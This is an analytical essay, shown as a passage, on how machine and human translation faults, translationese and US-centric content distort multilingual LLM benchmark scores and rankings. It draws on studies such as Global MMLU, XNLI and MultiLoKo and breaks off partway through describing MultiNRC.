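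GPT-4 answered 69 questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Azure's Spanish translation. Two experts found translation problems in 59 of them. After they corrected the Spanish, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 69 correctly, which raised its score on the whole set by 2.8 points. That gain probably overstates the effect of the translation errors a little. GPT-4 also got 21 questions wrong in English but right in Spanish, so its answers varied for reasons other than bad translation. It would presumably have got some of the 69 right on a second attempt without any correction.

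Translators have improved a lot since then, but fluent translations can still change a question. Besides the weakened "except", merged scientific terms and lost capital letters mentioned above, the Indic team found these faults in ARC and in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks:

| Fault | Example in the English test | What happens to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite options merged | decrease / increase / remain the same | Two options mean the same |
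| Formulas or units changed | 32 °F | The scientific content changes |
| Programming terms confused | substring / subsequence | It asks for a different program |
| Code translated | the search pattern `ab{2,3}` | The specification changes |
| Source error repaired | "all divisors" | It no longer matches the English |

In the last example, the MBPP description mentions all divisors of a number, but the reference program leaves out the number itself. For 6, the description implies 1, 2, 3 and 6, but the program uses only 1, 2 and 3. A model that follows the English description can therefore fail. If the translator writes "proper divisors" without noting the change, a model working from the translation is more likely to pass.

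Software doesn't reliably catch these faults, and it can also reject acceptable translations. As described above, native speakers accepted only 73.1% of a sample of translations that had passed the automatic check. They also reviewed the translations that still failed the check after correction, and found that only 54.8% needed changes.

### How faults change a score

Ingimundarson and colleagues ask whether a test with 80% valid and 20% severely flawed questions might still be good enough to compare models. A simple formula helps to answer this. Let *e* be the share of faulty questions, *a* the model's accuracy on sound questions and *g* the rate at which it gets the point on faulty ones. Then

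measured score = (1 − e)a + eg

If a model's true accuracy is a, and it scores g on the faulty questions, which make up a share e of the test, its measured score is a − e(a − g). The test therefore understates its accuracy by the share of faulty questions times the accuracy it loses on them. For example, if 20% of the questions on a four-option test are so garbled that models guess, a model with a true score of 90% gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25 = 77%, and one with a true score of 80% gets 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 25 = 69%. The difference between them shrinks from 10 points to 8.

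But perhaps the stronger model can work out what many of the garbled questions were meant to ask, and gets 60% of them right, while the weaker one still guesses. Now the scores are 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84% and 69%, and the difference is 15 points. For any two models, the measured difference is

(1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(g₁ − g₂)

Faults shrink the difference if the models are closer together on the faulty questions than on the sound ones, and stretch it if they are further apart. That depends on the kind of fault:

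| Fault | Example | A strong model will probably |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning still recoverable | *kalkúnn* in a list of countries | Answer correctly |
| Nothing to answer | *gös* 399 times | Guess |
| Meaning reversed, or wrong key | "not" left out | Get it wrong, more often than a guesser |
| Answer revealed | Gender agreement in WinoGrande | Do better than on a sound question |

When an error reverses a question's meaning, the model that reads better tends to score lower on that question. Suppose that the key is wrong on the faulty 20% and both models answer the questions as written. The stronger model can match the wrong key only when it makes a mistake, which happens on 10% of these questions. One in three of those mistakes matches the key, so *g* is about 3%. For the weaker model it is about 7%. The models score 72.7% and 65.3%, a difference of 7.3 points, which is slightly less than when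 both models guess.

Faulty questions reverse the order of two models only if the weaker model beats the stronger one on them by more than (1 − e)/e times the true difference, where e is the share of questions that are faulty. If 20% are faulty, the weaker model's lead on them has to be more than four times the true difference. For two models 10 points apart, that means a lead of more than 40 points, which is hard to imagine. For two models one point apart, just over 4 points is enough.

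Faulty questions also mean a test needs more questions to separate models. If they shrink the difference between two models' scores from 10 points to 8, telling it from chance takes roughly (10/8)² ≈ 1.6 times as many questions. A large test with 20% faulty questions may therefore still rank models that are far apart quite well. Ingimundarson and colleagues raise another problem that more questions wouldn't solve. Developers also use tests to decide how to improve their models, and a model tuned on bad Icelandic may end up writing it.

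### Measuring the damage

Real faults seem to be milder than in these examples, at least in well-resourced languages. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) re-examined the DeepL translations from the 2024 study. They used language models to mark errors in 651 translated questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (the English maths set behind MGSM), and ran eight models on the English and translated versions. Their examples include a French MMLU question in which "Wrong", a moral judgement, became *Faux* (false), and a Danish science question in which a shorter distance became a shorter time.

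They then estimated how much less likely a model was to answer correctly if the translation contained an error, controlling for the language, the test, the model, faults in the English, and whether the model had solved the English original. The estimates ranged from 5.6 to 7.5 points, depending on which language model had marked the errors. When GPT-5.2 marked them, 63% of the answers were to questions with at least one translation error, and the estimated drop was 6.8 points. Most of the errors did little harm. In the formula above, *e* is 0.63 and *a* − *g* is 6.8, so the average score is about 4.3 points too low.

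What counted as an error is somewhat uncertain. On 225 questions in nine languages, GPT-5.2's error markings matched those of professional translators only moderately (an F1 of 0.55), and the other three language models did much worse, but all four led to similar estimates. The study is also correlational, so questions that are hard to translate may be hard in other ways that the English score doesn't capture.

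Thellmann and colleagues also predicted how the models would rank if the translations had no errors, and the order hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their regression assumes that an error lowers every model's odds of success by the same factor, which makes a different order unlikely. It can't account for a strong model working out what a garbled question means while a weak one guesses.

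MGSM provides a more direct test, because Peter and colleagues corrected its questions and ran the same models again. GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, but most of that gap came from faults in the benchmark. The program that read the answers expected English number formats and misread French ones, and fixing this added ten points to the French score. Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points, which brought GPT-5 to 98.4% in French, compared with 99.6% in English. Reading Bengali numerals properly was enough to raise the Bengali score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 45.2% to 86.4%.

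The effect of the questions alone can be seen by using the improved answer-reading program on both the old and the new versions. Here are GPT-5 and a much smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, in %:

| Language | Original: GPT-5 | Original: Gemma | Difference | Corrected: GPT-5 | Corrected: Gemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 91.2 | 81.2 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 12.4 |
| Thai | 94.0 | 88.0 | 6.0 | 98.8 | 89.6 | 9.2 |
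| Telugu | 93.2 | 83.2 | 10.0 | 99.6 | 90.4 | 9.2 |
| Spanish | 95.6 | 88.4 | 7.2 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 4.0 |
| Average of ten languages | 93.7 | 85.1 | 8.6 | 99.2 | 90.4 | 8.8 |

The faulty questions lowered both models' scores by 5 to 6 points on average and barely changed the gap between them. In individual languages, they narrowed the gap by up to 3.2 points (Thai) or widened it by as much (Spanish). On 250 questions, 3.2 points is eight questions, so some of this variation is due to chance.

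The corrected scores may overstate how well the strong models perform. Peter and colleagues looked for faults by picking out translated questions that most strong models failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these again, then repeated this or reworded the English until models could solve them. They may have revised sound but difficult questions in the same way. The method also misses faults that don't stop strong models from answering correctly. In one German problem "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models solved it anyway, and the team found the mistake only by reading the question.

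In almost all of this evidence, faults lower scores, but some researchers have reported the opposite. Thellmann and colleagues report that Rochelle Choenni, Sara Rajaee and others, who machine-translated test data into 198 languages, found that such tests may overstate what models can do, especially in languages with few digital resources. Faults could contribute to this if they help the model. For example, an Icelandic question that still contains "bi-flagellate autotroph" tests Icelandic badly but may be easier for a model that knows its biology in English.

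## How translated text differs from native text

Even an error-free translation usually reads a little differently from text originally written in the language. Linguists call the difference translationese, a term Martin Gellerstam introduced in 1986 in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) explains that translations tend to be simpler than native text, more standard in their phrasing and more explicit, and to keep some features of the source language.

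Suppose an English story contains the sentence "It was pouring, and she didn't get home until midnight." Here is what a Dane might write to express the same thing, next to a translation (both invented for illustration):

| | Danish | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Native | *Det øsede ned, og hun kom først hjem ved midnat.* | It ladled down, and she came first home at midnight. |
| Translated | *Det regnede kraftigt, og derfor kom hun ikke hjem før midnat.* | It rained heavily, and therefore came she not home before midnight. |

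Both sentences are correct, so a reviewer would not mark the translated one as an error. But the translator replaced an idiom with plain words, added "therefore", and used *ikke … før*, which follows the English "not until", where Danes often prefer *først*. Translation can also affect word order. Danish sentences often begin with something other than the subject, as in *Den bog har jeg læst* ("that book have I read"). A translator who starts from "I have read that book" is more likely to write *Jeg har læst den bog*, which is also correct.

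### How easily software recognises it

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell native from translated text in five languages. It used surface features such as vocabulary variety, the share of small grammatical words and the order of parts of speech. It was right more than 99% of the time on European Parliament speeches in German, Spanish, Greek and English, and 87.5% of the time on Pashto Wikipedia text.

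The parliamentary passages were about 2,000 words and punctuation marks long, much longer than a typical benchmark question, so accuracy on a single multiple-choice item is unlikely to reach 99%. But a benchmark score averages over many questions, so a small effect on each could still change the score.

Generated benchmarks can have the same features as translated ones. Valentini and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B write texts directly in each language, and found some translationese in all of the languages, including English, though more in the others. The English result suggests that the program partly reacts to the general style of language models.

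The style of translated text also depends on the translator. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), earlier research found that machine-translated text has a poorer vocabulary than native text, and that language models translate more fluently and less literally than older systems. Two translated benchmarks made five years apart may therefore differ in style even if both translations are accurate.

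Researchers have found that translationese can raise or lower a model's score. Simple, explicit sentences are easier to understand, and a model that learned a language partly from translated web pages has seen many like them. But translation can also break a link between two parts of a test item, for example if a passage and its question share a word in English that gets translated as two different words.

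### Test sets for machine translation

The first evidence that translated text is easier comes from tests of translation systems. WMT, a yearly competition, used to save money by using the same news sentences to test translation in both directions. Half of the Chinese sentences in its 2017 test came from Chinese news, and people had translated the other half from English news.

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating a Chinese test set into English, meaning that judges' scores for the system and for human translators didn't differ significantly. However, half of the test sentences came from English news that people had translated into Chinese, so the system was translating them back into English.

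In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues asked five bilingual judges, two of them professional translators, to rank Microsoft's output against a human translation and Google Translate. The human translation was clearly better than Microsoft's on sentences originally written in Chinese, but Microsoft's was slightly ahead, though not significantly, on sentences originally written in English.

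Toral and colleagues also measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In samples of equal size, this ratio was 13% higher in the native Chinese than in the translated Chinese. In Microsoft's data, its system scored over 6 points higher (out of 100) on the translated Chinese than on the native, and Google's scored over 10 points higher, while the human translators' scores barely changed.

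Zhang and Toral looked at 17 translation directions in the WMT competitions of 2016 to 2018. In every direction, the best system scored higher on translated input than on native input, but the difference varied widely. For English to Turkish in 2017, the best system got about 40 points on native English and 65 on English that people had translated from Turkish. For Russian to English in 2018, the difference was 0.1 points.

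Some rankings also changed. One Russian-English system went from fifth place to a tie for first when only native Russian text counted. For English to Finnish in 2018, Kendall's coefficient between the ranking on all sentences and the ranking on native sentences was only 0.30, but it was 0.97 when systems without a significant difference between them counted as tied. Most of the changes were therefore among systems that did not differ significantly.

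The effect was smaller in translation directions where the best system was better. The calculation itself partly produces this pattern, so it is only limited evidence that the effect is small for today's much stronger models. Zhang and Toral compared the score on native sentences with the drop from the full set to those same sentences. If the native half happened to contain unusually hard sentences, the score would be lower and the drop larger, regardless of the system's quality.

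*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) compared results on the native and translated halves of the test sets for all systems from 2017 and 2018. The average advantage on translated input was smallest for Russian to English, at 1.65 points, and largest for English to Latvian, at 18.04. Human judges ranked the systems in a similar order on both halves in most cases. Rankings by BLEU, an automatic measure that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, sometimes differed widely between the halves.

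Graham and colleagues repeated Microsoft's test of parity between human and machine translation, using about 900 native Chinese sentences per system instead of 92. The human translation scored 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. They recommended that future tests exclude input sentences that are themselves translations.

These results don't carry over directly to question answering. A sentence translated from English into Chinese is especially easy to translate back, because it keeps traces of the English wording that the system has to produce. A model answering a multiple-choice question in Chinese only has to pick an option. The traces might still help if the model works partly through English internally, as some research suggests, but the 18-point difference for Latvian doesn't show how much.

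### Broken links between two texts

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) reports a case where translation made a test harder. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For XNLI, a test set for this task in 15 languages, professional translators translated the English premises and hypotheses separately.

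Translation can reduce the number of words that a premise and hypothesis share. In an invented example, the premise "The lawyer bought a new car in Madrid" contains every word of the hypothesis "The lawyer bought a car". In Spanish, the premise might become *El abogado compró un coche nuevo en Madrid* and the hypothesis *El letrado adquirió un automóvil*. Both translations are fine and the premise still implies the hypothesis, but the two sentences now share only *el* and *un*. Models of that time relied heavily on shared words as a sign of implication.

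In one third of the pairs in XNLI, one sentence implies the other. XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on ordinary English pairs, labeled 32.4% of the English pairs as implications but only 27.0% of the translated ones. Artetxe and colleagues then translated the English training pairs into Finnish and back, again handling each sentence separately. Training on these pairs raised XLM-R's average accuracy from 81.0% to 83.2%, although the training data included no new languages or additional examples.

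The round-tripped training data could have improved the model in general, not just on translated tests. To find out, the researchers had Spanish speakers write 2,490 new pairs and professionals translate them into English. With the round-tripped data, XLM-R's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.8% on the English translation but barely changed on the native Spanish, going from 81.0% to 80.8%. The gain was therefore specific to translated tests, and XNLI had overstated how much worse models do outside English.

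On two question-answering tests, the gain was small or inconsistent when models read the tests in the target language. The translators of those tests had seen the passage along with each question, so they could keep the wording consistent. Artetxe and colleagues recommend either writing native questions in every language or translating whole documents at once. They also note that relying on shared words is a shortcut, so a translation that removes them may make the test better.

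### When the training data is translated too

So far, only the test was translated, but developers often translate training data as well. A translated test may then fail to show how that data affected the model. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* with eight base models: Llama 2 7B, two Gemma models and five Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A base model has learned to continue text, and instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests, using a few thousand examples of requests and good answers.

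The native examples came from Aya, a dataset that volunteers wrote in their own languages: 3,854 in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese. For the translated versions, Chen and colleagues took the same number of Aya's English examples and translated them with Google Translate or with Command R, a Cohere model. They tuned every model separately on each version, one language at a time, and then ran it on several benchmarks. Here are the scores averaged over the eight models, in %:

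| Benchmark | How people or models made it | Native tuning | Command R tuning | Google tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (Russian, F1) | Native | 28.3 | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | Native | 52.7 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | Native | 53.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| XQuAD (exact match) | Human translation | 25.1 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| MGSM | Human translation | 23.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| MMLU | ChatGPT translation | 42.2 | 41.5 | 41.6 |

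Models tuned on native examples did better on average than models tuned on translated ones on the three native tests, but the choice of tuning data made almost no difference on MGSM and the translated MMLU. The contrast was especially large for Qwen 1.5 4B, where native tuning raised the score by about 6 points on C-Eval and less than 2 on the translated MMLU. A developer who looked only at the translated MMLU would conclude that translated training data was good enough.

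But translated tests don't always hide the difference, and a test's format can matter more than whether it was translated. XQuAD is a human translation of an English reading test, and it has the largest difference in the table. Unlike the translated MMLU, it requires the model to write its answer instead of choosing a letter. Strict scoring doesn't explain the result, because a more lenient measure also favoured native tuning by a wide margin.

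Results on open-ended questions were less clear. When GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to 50 translated questions, models tuned on native data scored much higher than those tuned on translated data. Gemma 7B scored 216.5 out of 250 with native tuning, and 150.0 and 157.3 with translated tuning. Most of the difference disappeared when Cohere's Command R+ judged answers to the same questions, and on native questions neither judge consistently preferred native tuning. If translated questions simply hid the weaknesses of translated training data, the difference should have been larger on native questions.

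### The round-trip test

Translated examples differ from native ones in wording, which has traces of translation and sometimes errors, and in content, which comes from the English-speaking world. Models trained on the translated Chinese examples may have done badly on CMMLU simply because they learned nothing about China from them.

Chen and colleagues separated the effects of wording and content with round-trip translation. They machine-translated the native Chinese examples into English and then back into Chinese, which kept the native content but changed the wording. These examples should work better than the ones translated once from English if content is the main problem, and at least as badly if wording is.

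On CMMLU, the round-tripped examples worked better in all ten comparisons (five models and two translators). Averaged over these, the scores were:

- 59.4% with native examples
- 58.3% with round-tripped examples
- 56.3% with examples translated from English

About 1.1 points of the 3.1-point difference between native and translated tuning are associated with wording and 2.0 with content. Translating text twice probably distorts it more than translating it once, so 1.1 may overstate the effect of wording. On the Russian TyDi QA, round-tripped examples did better in four of five comparisons with Google Translate but only two of five with Command R.

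The experiment is about training data, but the same control works for test questions. A researcher can take a native test, translate it into English and back, and give models both versions. Both have the same content, so any change in the score comes from the wording or from translation errors. Comparing a native exam with a translated MMLU can't separate these effects from differences in subject matter.

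### Evidence from current models

Most of the models in these studies are now very old, and the strongest recent evidence that translated wording still matters is from November 2026. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open-weight models with 26 to 57 billion parameters, built on bases such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. These are decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. They answered the same XNLI and Belebele questions in English, in the human translation that comes with each test, and in a new translation by a language model:

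| Test | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 |
| XNLI | 91.2 | 87.1 | 81.2 |

The models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was significant in 12. On Belebele in Tamil, scores were 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the language model's. Someone who used only the language model's translations would see a much smaller drop outside English.

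Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays closer to the English and is therefore easier for other models. The human translations may also be flawed. Belebele's Icelandic version has a bird in a list of countries, as described above, and XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately. If the language model received both sentences together, it could keep their wording consistent, and the higher scores on its translation would then be more accurate. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares two translations and no native text.

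*mmPISA-bench* (2026) also suggests that the quality of the human translation matters. It uses questions from PISA, the international school test, in 43 languages. Two models did no worse on machine translations than on the original human ones, and in several settings they did marginally better. The difference is in the same direction as for Belebele and XNLI, but much smaller.

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to measure the effect of wording alone in Chinese. They translated Chinese versions of MMLU and Belebele questions back into English and tested three OpenAI models on both the original English questions and the round-tripped ones. The models scored 2.2 points lower on the round-tripped questions, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.4. One model often returned no readable answer, and without it the difference fell to 1.5 points and was no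 longer distinguishable from zero. Since a round trip also adds errors, the effect of wording alone was probably smaller than these differences.

Lin and colleagues had DeepSeek's chat model rewrite 119 of the translated MMLU questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content. Five models then scored 2.5 points higher on average, but the interval ran from −1.7 to 7.1. They stress that the gain was concentrated in about 30 questions with strong traces of translation, where scores rose 10.3 points, while scores on questions with weak traces fell 1.5 points.

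I don't think this contrast shows much, because the questions were grouped by how three OpenAI models had answered them, not by their wording. The "strong traces" group contained questions that all three models had answered correctly in English and at least one had got wrong in Chinese. The "weak traces" group contained questions that all three had got right in both languages. Those models therefore started at 100% on the "weak traces" questions and could only lose points, while they had points to regain on the "strong traces" questions. Even a rewrite that changed nothing important would probably have produced a similar pattern.

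The most informative experiment would test current models on both native questions and careful translations of them. Artetxe and colleagues made this comparison with their Spanish pairs in 2020, but nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026.

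## Questions about local knowledge

Even a perfectly translated question can have the wrong answer for the country where the new language is spoken. For example, an American test might include a question about the minimum age for buying beer, with 21 as the correct answer. If the test is translated into Danish, the listed answer is still 21, but a 16-year-old can buy ordinary beer in a Danish shop, so a model that answers correctly for Denmark is marked wrong.

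Most questions about local knowledge name the country they concern, so their answers stay correct in translation, but they still test foreign knowledge. MMLU's Moral Scenarios subject asks whether certain actions are wrong by moral standards in the US. A model's score on a Swahili translation shows how well it knows American opinion. Localisation can replace a name or a unit, but turning a question about the US Constitution into one about Kenya's means writing a new question.

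### Culturally sensitive questions in MMLU

Cohere measured how much of MMLU depends on this kind of knowledge. For *Global MMLU*, 200 annotators read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people read each question and marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. If at least half of them marked the same kind of knowledge as necessary, Cohere labelled the question culturally sensitive. It labelled the rest culturally agnostic and applied the same labels to the translations in 41 other languages.

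The sensitive questions numbered 792, or 28%. That is about twice the share Thellmann and colleagues found in the Swedish exam questions, but the Swedish exams presumably ask mostly about Sweden. Of the culture labels in MMLU, 86.5% were for Western culture, 4% for South Asian and 1.1% for African. Almost three quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States. Of the region labels, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe.

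One might expect models to do worse on the sensitive questions, especially outside English. In Cohere's tests of 12 open models they did better (average accuracy in %):

| Models | Neutral questions | Sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small (7 to 12 billion parameters) | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Mid-size (27 to 34 billion) | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| Large (70 billion and more) | 61.6 | 66.8 |

The main reason is probably the mix of subjects. Humanities and social sciences make up 82% of the sensitive questions but only 29% of the neutral ones, and almost half of the neutral ones are about science, technology and mathematics, where these models scored lower. For example, a model that got 75% on humanities and social sciences and 55% on everything else, whether or not a question needed cultural knowledge, would score about 71% on the sensitive questions and 61% on the neutral ones. That 10-point difference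 would come entirely from the mix of subjects.

Cohere also made a smaller version, *Global MMLU Lite*, with 200 questions of each kind per language. On this version, models did better on the neutral questions. Making the groups equal in size can't reverse the result by itself, so the mix of questions in each group must also have changed. Whether American content makes a translated test easier or harder therefore depends a good deal on what else is in the test.

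### Rankings on sensitive and neutral questions

Cohere ranked 14 models (the 12 open ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in each language on all 2,850 questions, and then on each group separately. Compared with the full sample, an average of 3.4 models changed places on the neutral questions, by 3.7 places in total, and 5.7 models changed places on the sensitive questions, by 7.3 places in total. In French, for example, two of Cohere's own models, Aya Expanse 32B and Command R, each rose two places on the sensitive questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell three.

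Cohere concludes that a translated MMLU distorts rankings, and recommends reporting scores on culturally sensitive and neutral questions separately. Separate scores are useful, but the counts of rank changes are weaker evidence than they look. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the full ranking. There are only 792 sensitive questions, so chance alone can move a score on them by about 3.4 points in either direction. A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw 792 questions at random and count how many models change rank in each draw.

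Some of the changes look systematic. The larger Qwen 2.5 32B fell one place on the sensitive questions in Chinese, French and German, among other languages. But every language has the same 792 questions, so seeing the same drop in several languages adds little evidence. The drop could also come from the mix of subjects, since a model that is better at mathematics than at history would fall in any language on a set with almost no mathematics.

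### Local questions in 31 languages

Labels on English questions can show how US-centric a translated test is, but not how well models would answer questions about other places. To measure this, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 local questions in each of 31 languages, including English, for *MultiLoKo*, a benchmark from Meta.

The MultiLoKo benchmark draws on the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language from 2016 to 2021. Annotators rated each passage's topic from 1 (most local, such as a small town's radio station) to 5 (known worldwide, such as Cristiano Ronaldo). The team kept topics rated 3 or lower, where 3 means that the whole country knows the topic but few foreigners do. Native speakers then wrote a question about each remaining passage, with one short answer that wouldn't change over time. A second group reviewed the questions, and two more people answered each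 one. If either disagreed with the key, the team dropped the question.

MultiWikiQA also starts from Wikipedia, but a model wrote its questions, and the tested model can read the article. People wrote MultiLoKo's questions, and the tested model has to answer them without the article. Hupkes and Bogoychev scored the MultiLoKo answers by exact match, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

Eleven models were tested on half of the questions, and the other half, which covers less visited pages, was kept for a private test. Scores were low, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging 34.4%, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 34.3% and GPT-4o 34.0%. They differed much more between languages than between these models, and GPT-4o's best and worst languages were almost 49 points apart.

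To compare local and translated questions, the team had people translate the English questions into the 30 other languages and the questions in those languages into English. It also made a second version of each translation with Google Translate. For Bengali, say, this gives four scores:

| Questions | Asked in Bengali | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Written for Bengali speakers | A | B |
| Written for English speakers | C | D |

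The mother tongue effect, A − B, compares the same Bengali questions in two languages and is positive if the model does better in Bengali. The locality effect, A − C, compares the two sets of questions in the same language and is positive if the model does better on the local questions than on the translated English ones. The native-synthetic gap defined earlier is C − A, the locality effect with the opposite sign.

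Hupkes and Bogoychev define the locality effect in two opposite ways. One passage of their paper subtracts the local score from the translated score (C − A), but their summary of the metrics and the caption of their chart do the reverse (A − C). Only A − C fits their finding that the 11 models rank in the same order on local and translated questions. Under that definition, subtracting each model's average locality effect from its local score should give its translated score, and doing this leaves the order unchanged. Under C − A, the same subtraction would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth place to fourth.

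### The same question in two languages

Models tend to be better in English than in other languages, so one might expect them to answer a Bengali question more often in English translation. For most languages the opposite happened. Here are six of the models, with the effects averaged over 30 languages, in points:

| Model | Score on local questions (%) | Mother tongue effect | Locality effect | Overlap (%) |
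|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | +6.1 | +0.4 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | +6.4 | +0.6 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9 | +2.7 | −0.3 | 45 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6 | −2.2 | −0.7 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | +2.5 | −2.3 | 40 |

Models probably answer questions about a Bengali radio station better in Bengali because they have read about it mostly in Bengali, and what they learned there doesn't fully carry over to English. This advantage apparently outweighed the models' generally better performance in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mother tongue effect of 24 points is an artefact. When asked in English, it wrote long answers despite the instructions and so got almost no points under exact match. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore left it out of this comparison.

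Not every language fits the pattern. Models did better on the Hindi questions when they were asked in English. Bengali ranked 26th of the 31 languages by average score on local questions, but fourth when the same questions were translated into English. The models could therefore answer many of the questions in English but not in Bengali, so those questions were not too obscure for them.

The last column of the table shows the questions that a model answered correctly in both languages, as a share of those it answered correctly in at least one. The highest figure is 46%. If a model with that overlap answered 30 of 100 questions correctly in Bengali and 30 in English, about 19 would be the same questions, while 11 would be right only in Bengali and 11 only in English. A user who asked in both languages would get correct answers to about 41 questions, over a third more than in either language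 alone.

The overlap probably understates how much knowledge the languages share. Exact match can reject a correct answer in one language because of its form, and models also change their answers when a question is reworded in the same language. Comparing the overlap between languages with the overlap between rewordings in one language would show how much of the disagreement comes from switching languages. Low scores also make low overlap possible. A model that got 90% right in both languages would have an overlap of at least 80%, however poorly its knowledge transferred.

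### Local and translated questions in one language

The average locality effects in the table are close to zero, and for the three best models they are all below one point. By that measure, translated English questions are a nearly perfect substitute for local ones. In single languages they can be far off:

| Model | Lowest locality effect in any language | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −22 | +14 | +0.4 |
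| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −21 | +15 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −13 | +17 | +0.6 |

In one language, GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions than on the translated ones, and in another it scored 14 points higher. A translated benchmark would have overstated its local knowledge in the first language and understated it in the second. The average difference across languages is small because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

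The margin of error that Hupkes and Bogoychev give for the average also gives a rough estimate of how much languages vary around it. For GPT-4o the margin is ±2.9 points, which is two standard errors over 30 languages, so the standard deviation between languages is about 1.45 × √30 ≈ 8 points. With 250 questions in each set and a score near 34%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points. Most of the variation seems to be real, and a difference of 22 points is far too large to be chance.

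But a real difference isn't necessarily a difference in the model's knowledge. Different people wrote the questions in each language, and some wrote harder questions than others. Tagalog had the second-highest average score, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its writers asked easier questions. A large positive locality effect in Tagalog could mean that the model knows the Philippines well, or only that the Tagalog questions were easy. The translated questions don't have this problem, because they are the same in every language.

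All 11 models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions. However, these rankings use averages over all the languages, where most of the locality effect cancels out. The models' average scores also range from 2.5% to 34.4%, so most of the ranking would be hard to change. Someone choosing a model for one language needs the ranking in that language, which the Nordic and Baltic comparisons described later examine.

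The choice of questions matters much more for a developer deciding which languages to improve. Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the languages by average score on each set, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.78. It was often lower for single models, such as GPT-4o (0.64) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.54). A team that used only translated questions might spend its effort on a language whose speakers already get fairly good answers about their own country.

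MultiLoKo probably shows larger effects than a translated MMLU would, because its English questions are deliberately local too. Its translated questions therefore cover things that people in the English-speaking world know and others mostly don't. Cohere labeled 72% of MMLU questions as not depending on culture or region.

### Human and machine translations in MultiLoKo

Every model scored lower on average on questions translated by Google Translate than on the same questions translated by humans. The drop was between 2% and 34% of the score on the human translation. For GPT-4o it was 4.5 points. The difference varied more in individual languages, and some models lost more than 20 points in one language and gained up to 10 in another. In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, models on average did better on the machine translation.

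The ranking of the 11 models barely changed, with a Spearman's coefficient of 0.97. Three pairs of adjacent models swapped places, and none of those pairs had significantly different scores to begin with. The ranking of the languages changed more, with a correlation of 0.88.

In the comparison by Du and colleagues described earlier, models did better on a machine translation than on a human one. Similarly, in *Global MMLU*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine-translated version of the sensitive questions in Yoruba than on the human version. Cohere suggests that the models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. Those tests are all multiple choice, while answers in MultiLoKo are names, dates and places that must match the key. If a translation program gets a surname or film title wrong, the model may not recognise who or what the question is about.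 An error in the translated key would be worse, since correct answers would be marked wrong.

The 11 models tested in MultiLoKo date from 2024, and newer models have superseded them all. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, lists GPT-5.5 Pro from April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 among the models that have since set records. The top score of 34% therefore doesn't show what current models know about Sweden or Bengal, and the 22-point differences may have shrunk as well. But errors can still cancel out in any average over many languages and hide differences, regardless of which models are tested.

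### Reasoning questions from native speakers

MultiLoKo's questions mostly ask for a single fact. In July 2025, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025), in *MultiNRC*, released 1,055 questions from the company Scale AI that also require reasoning. Native speakers wrote them in French, Spanish and Chinese, in four categories:

| Category | Example | What the model needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A French riddle about a word that is masculine in the singular and feminine in the plural | That *délice* (delight) behaves this way |
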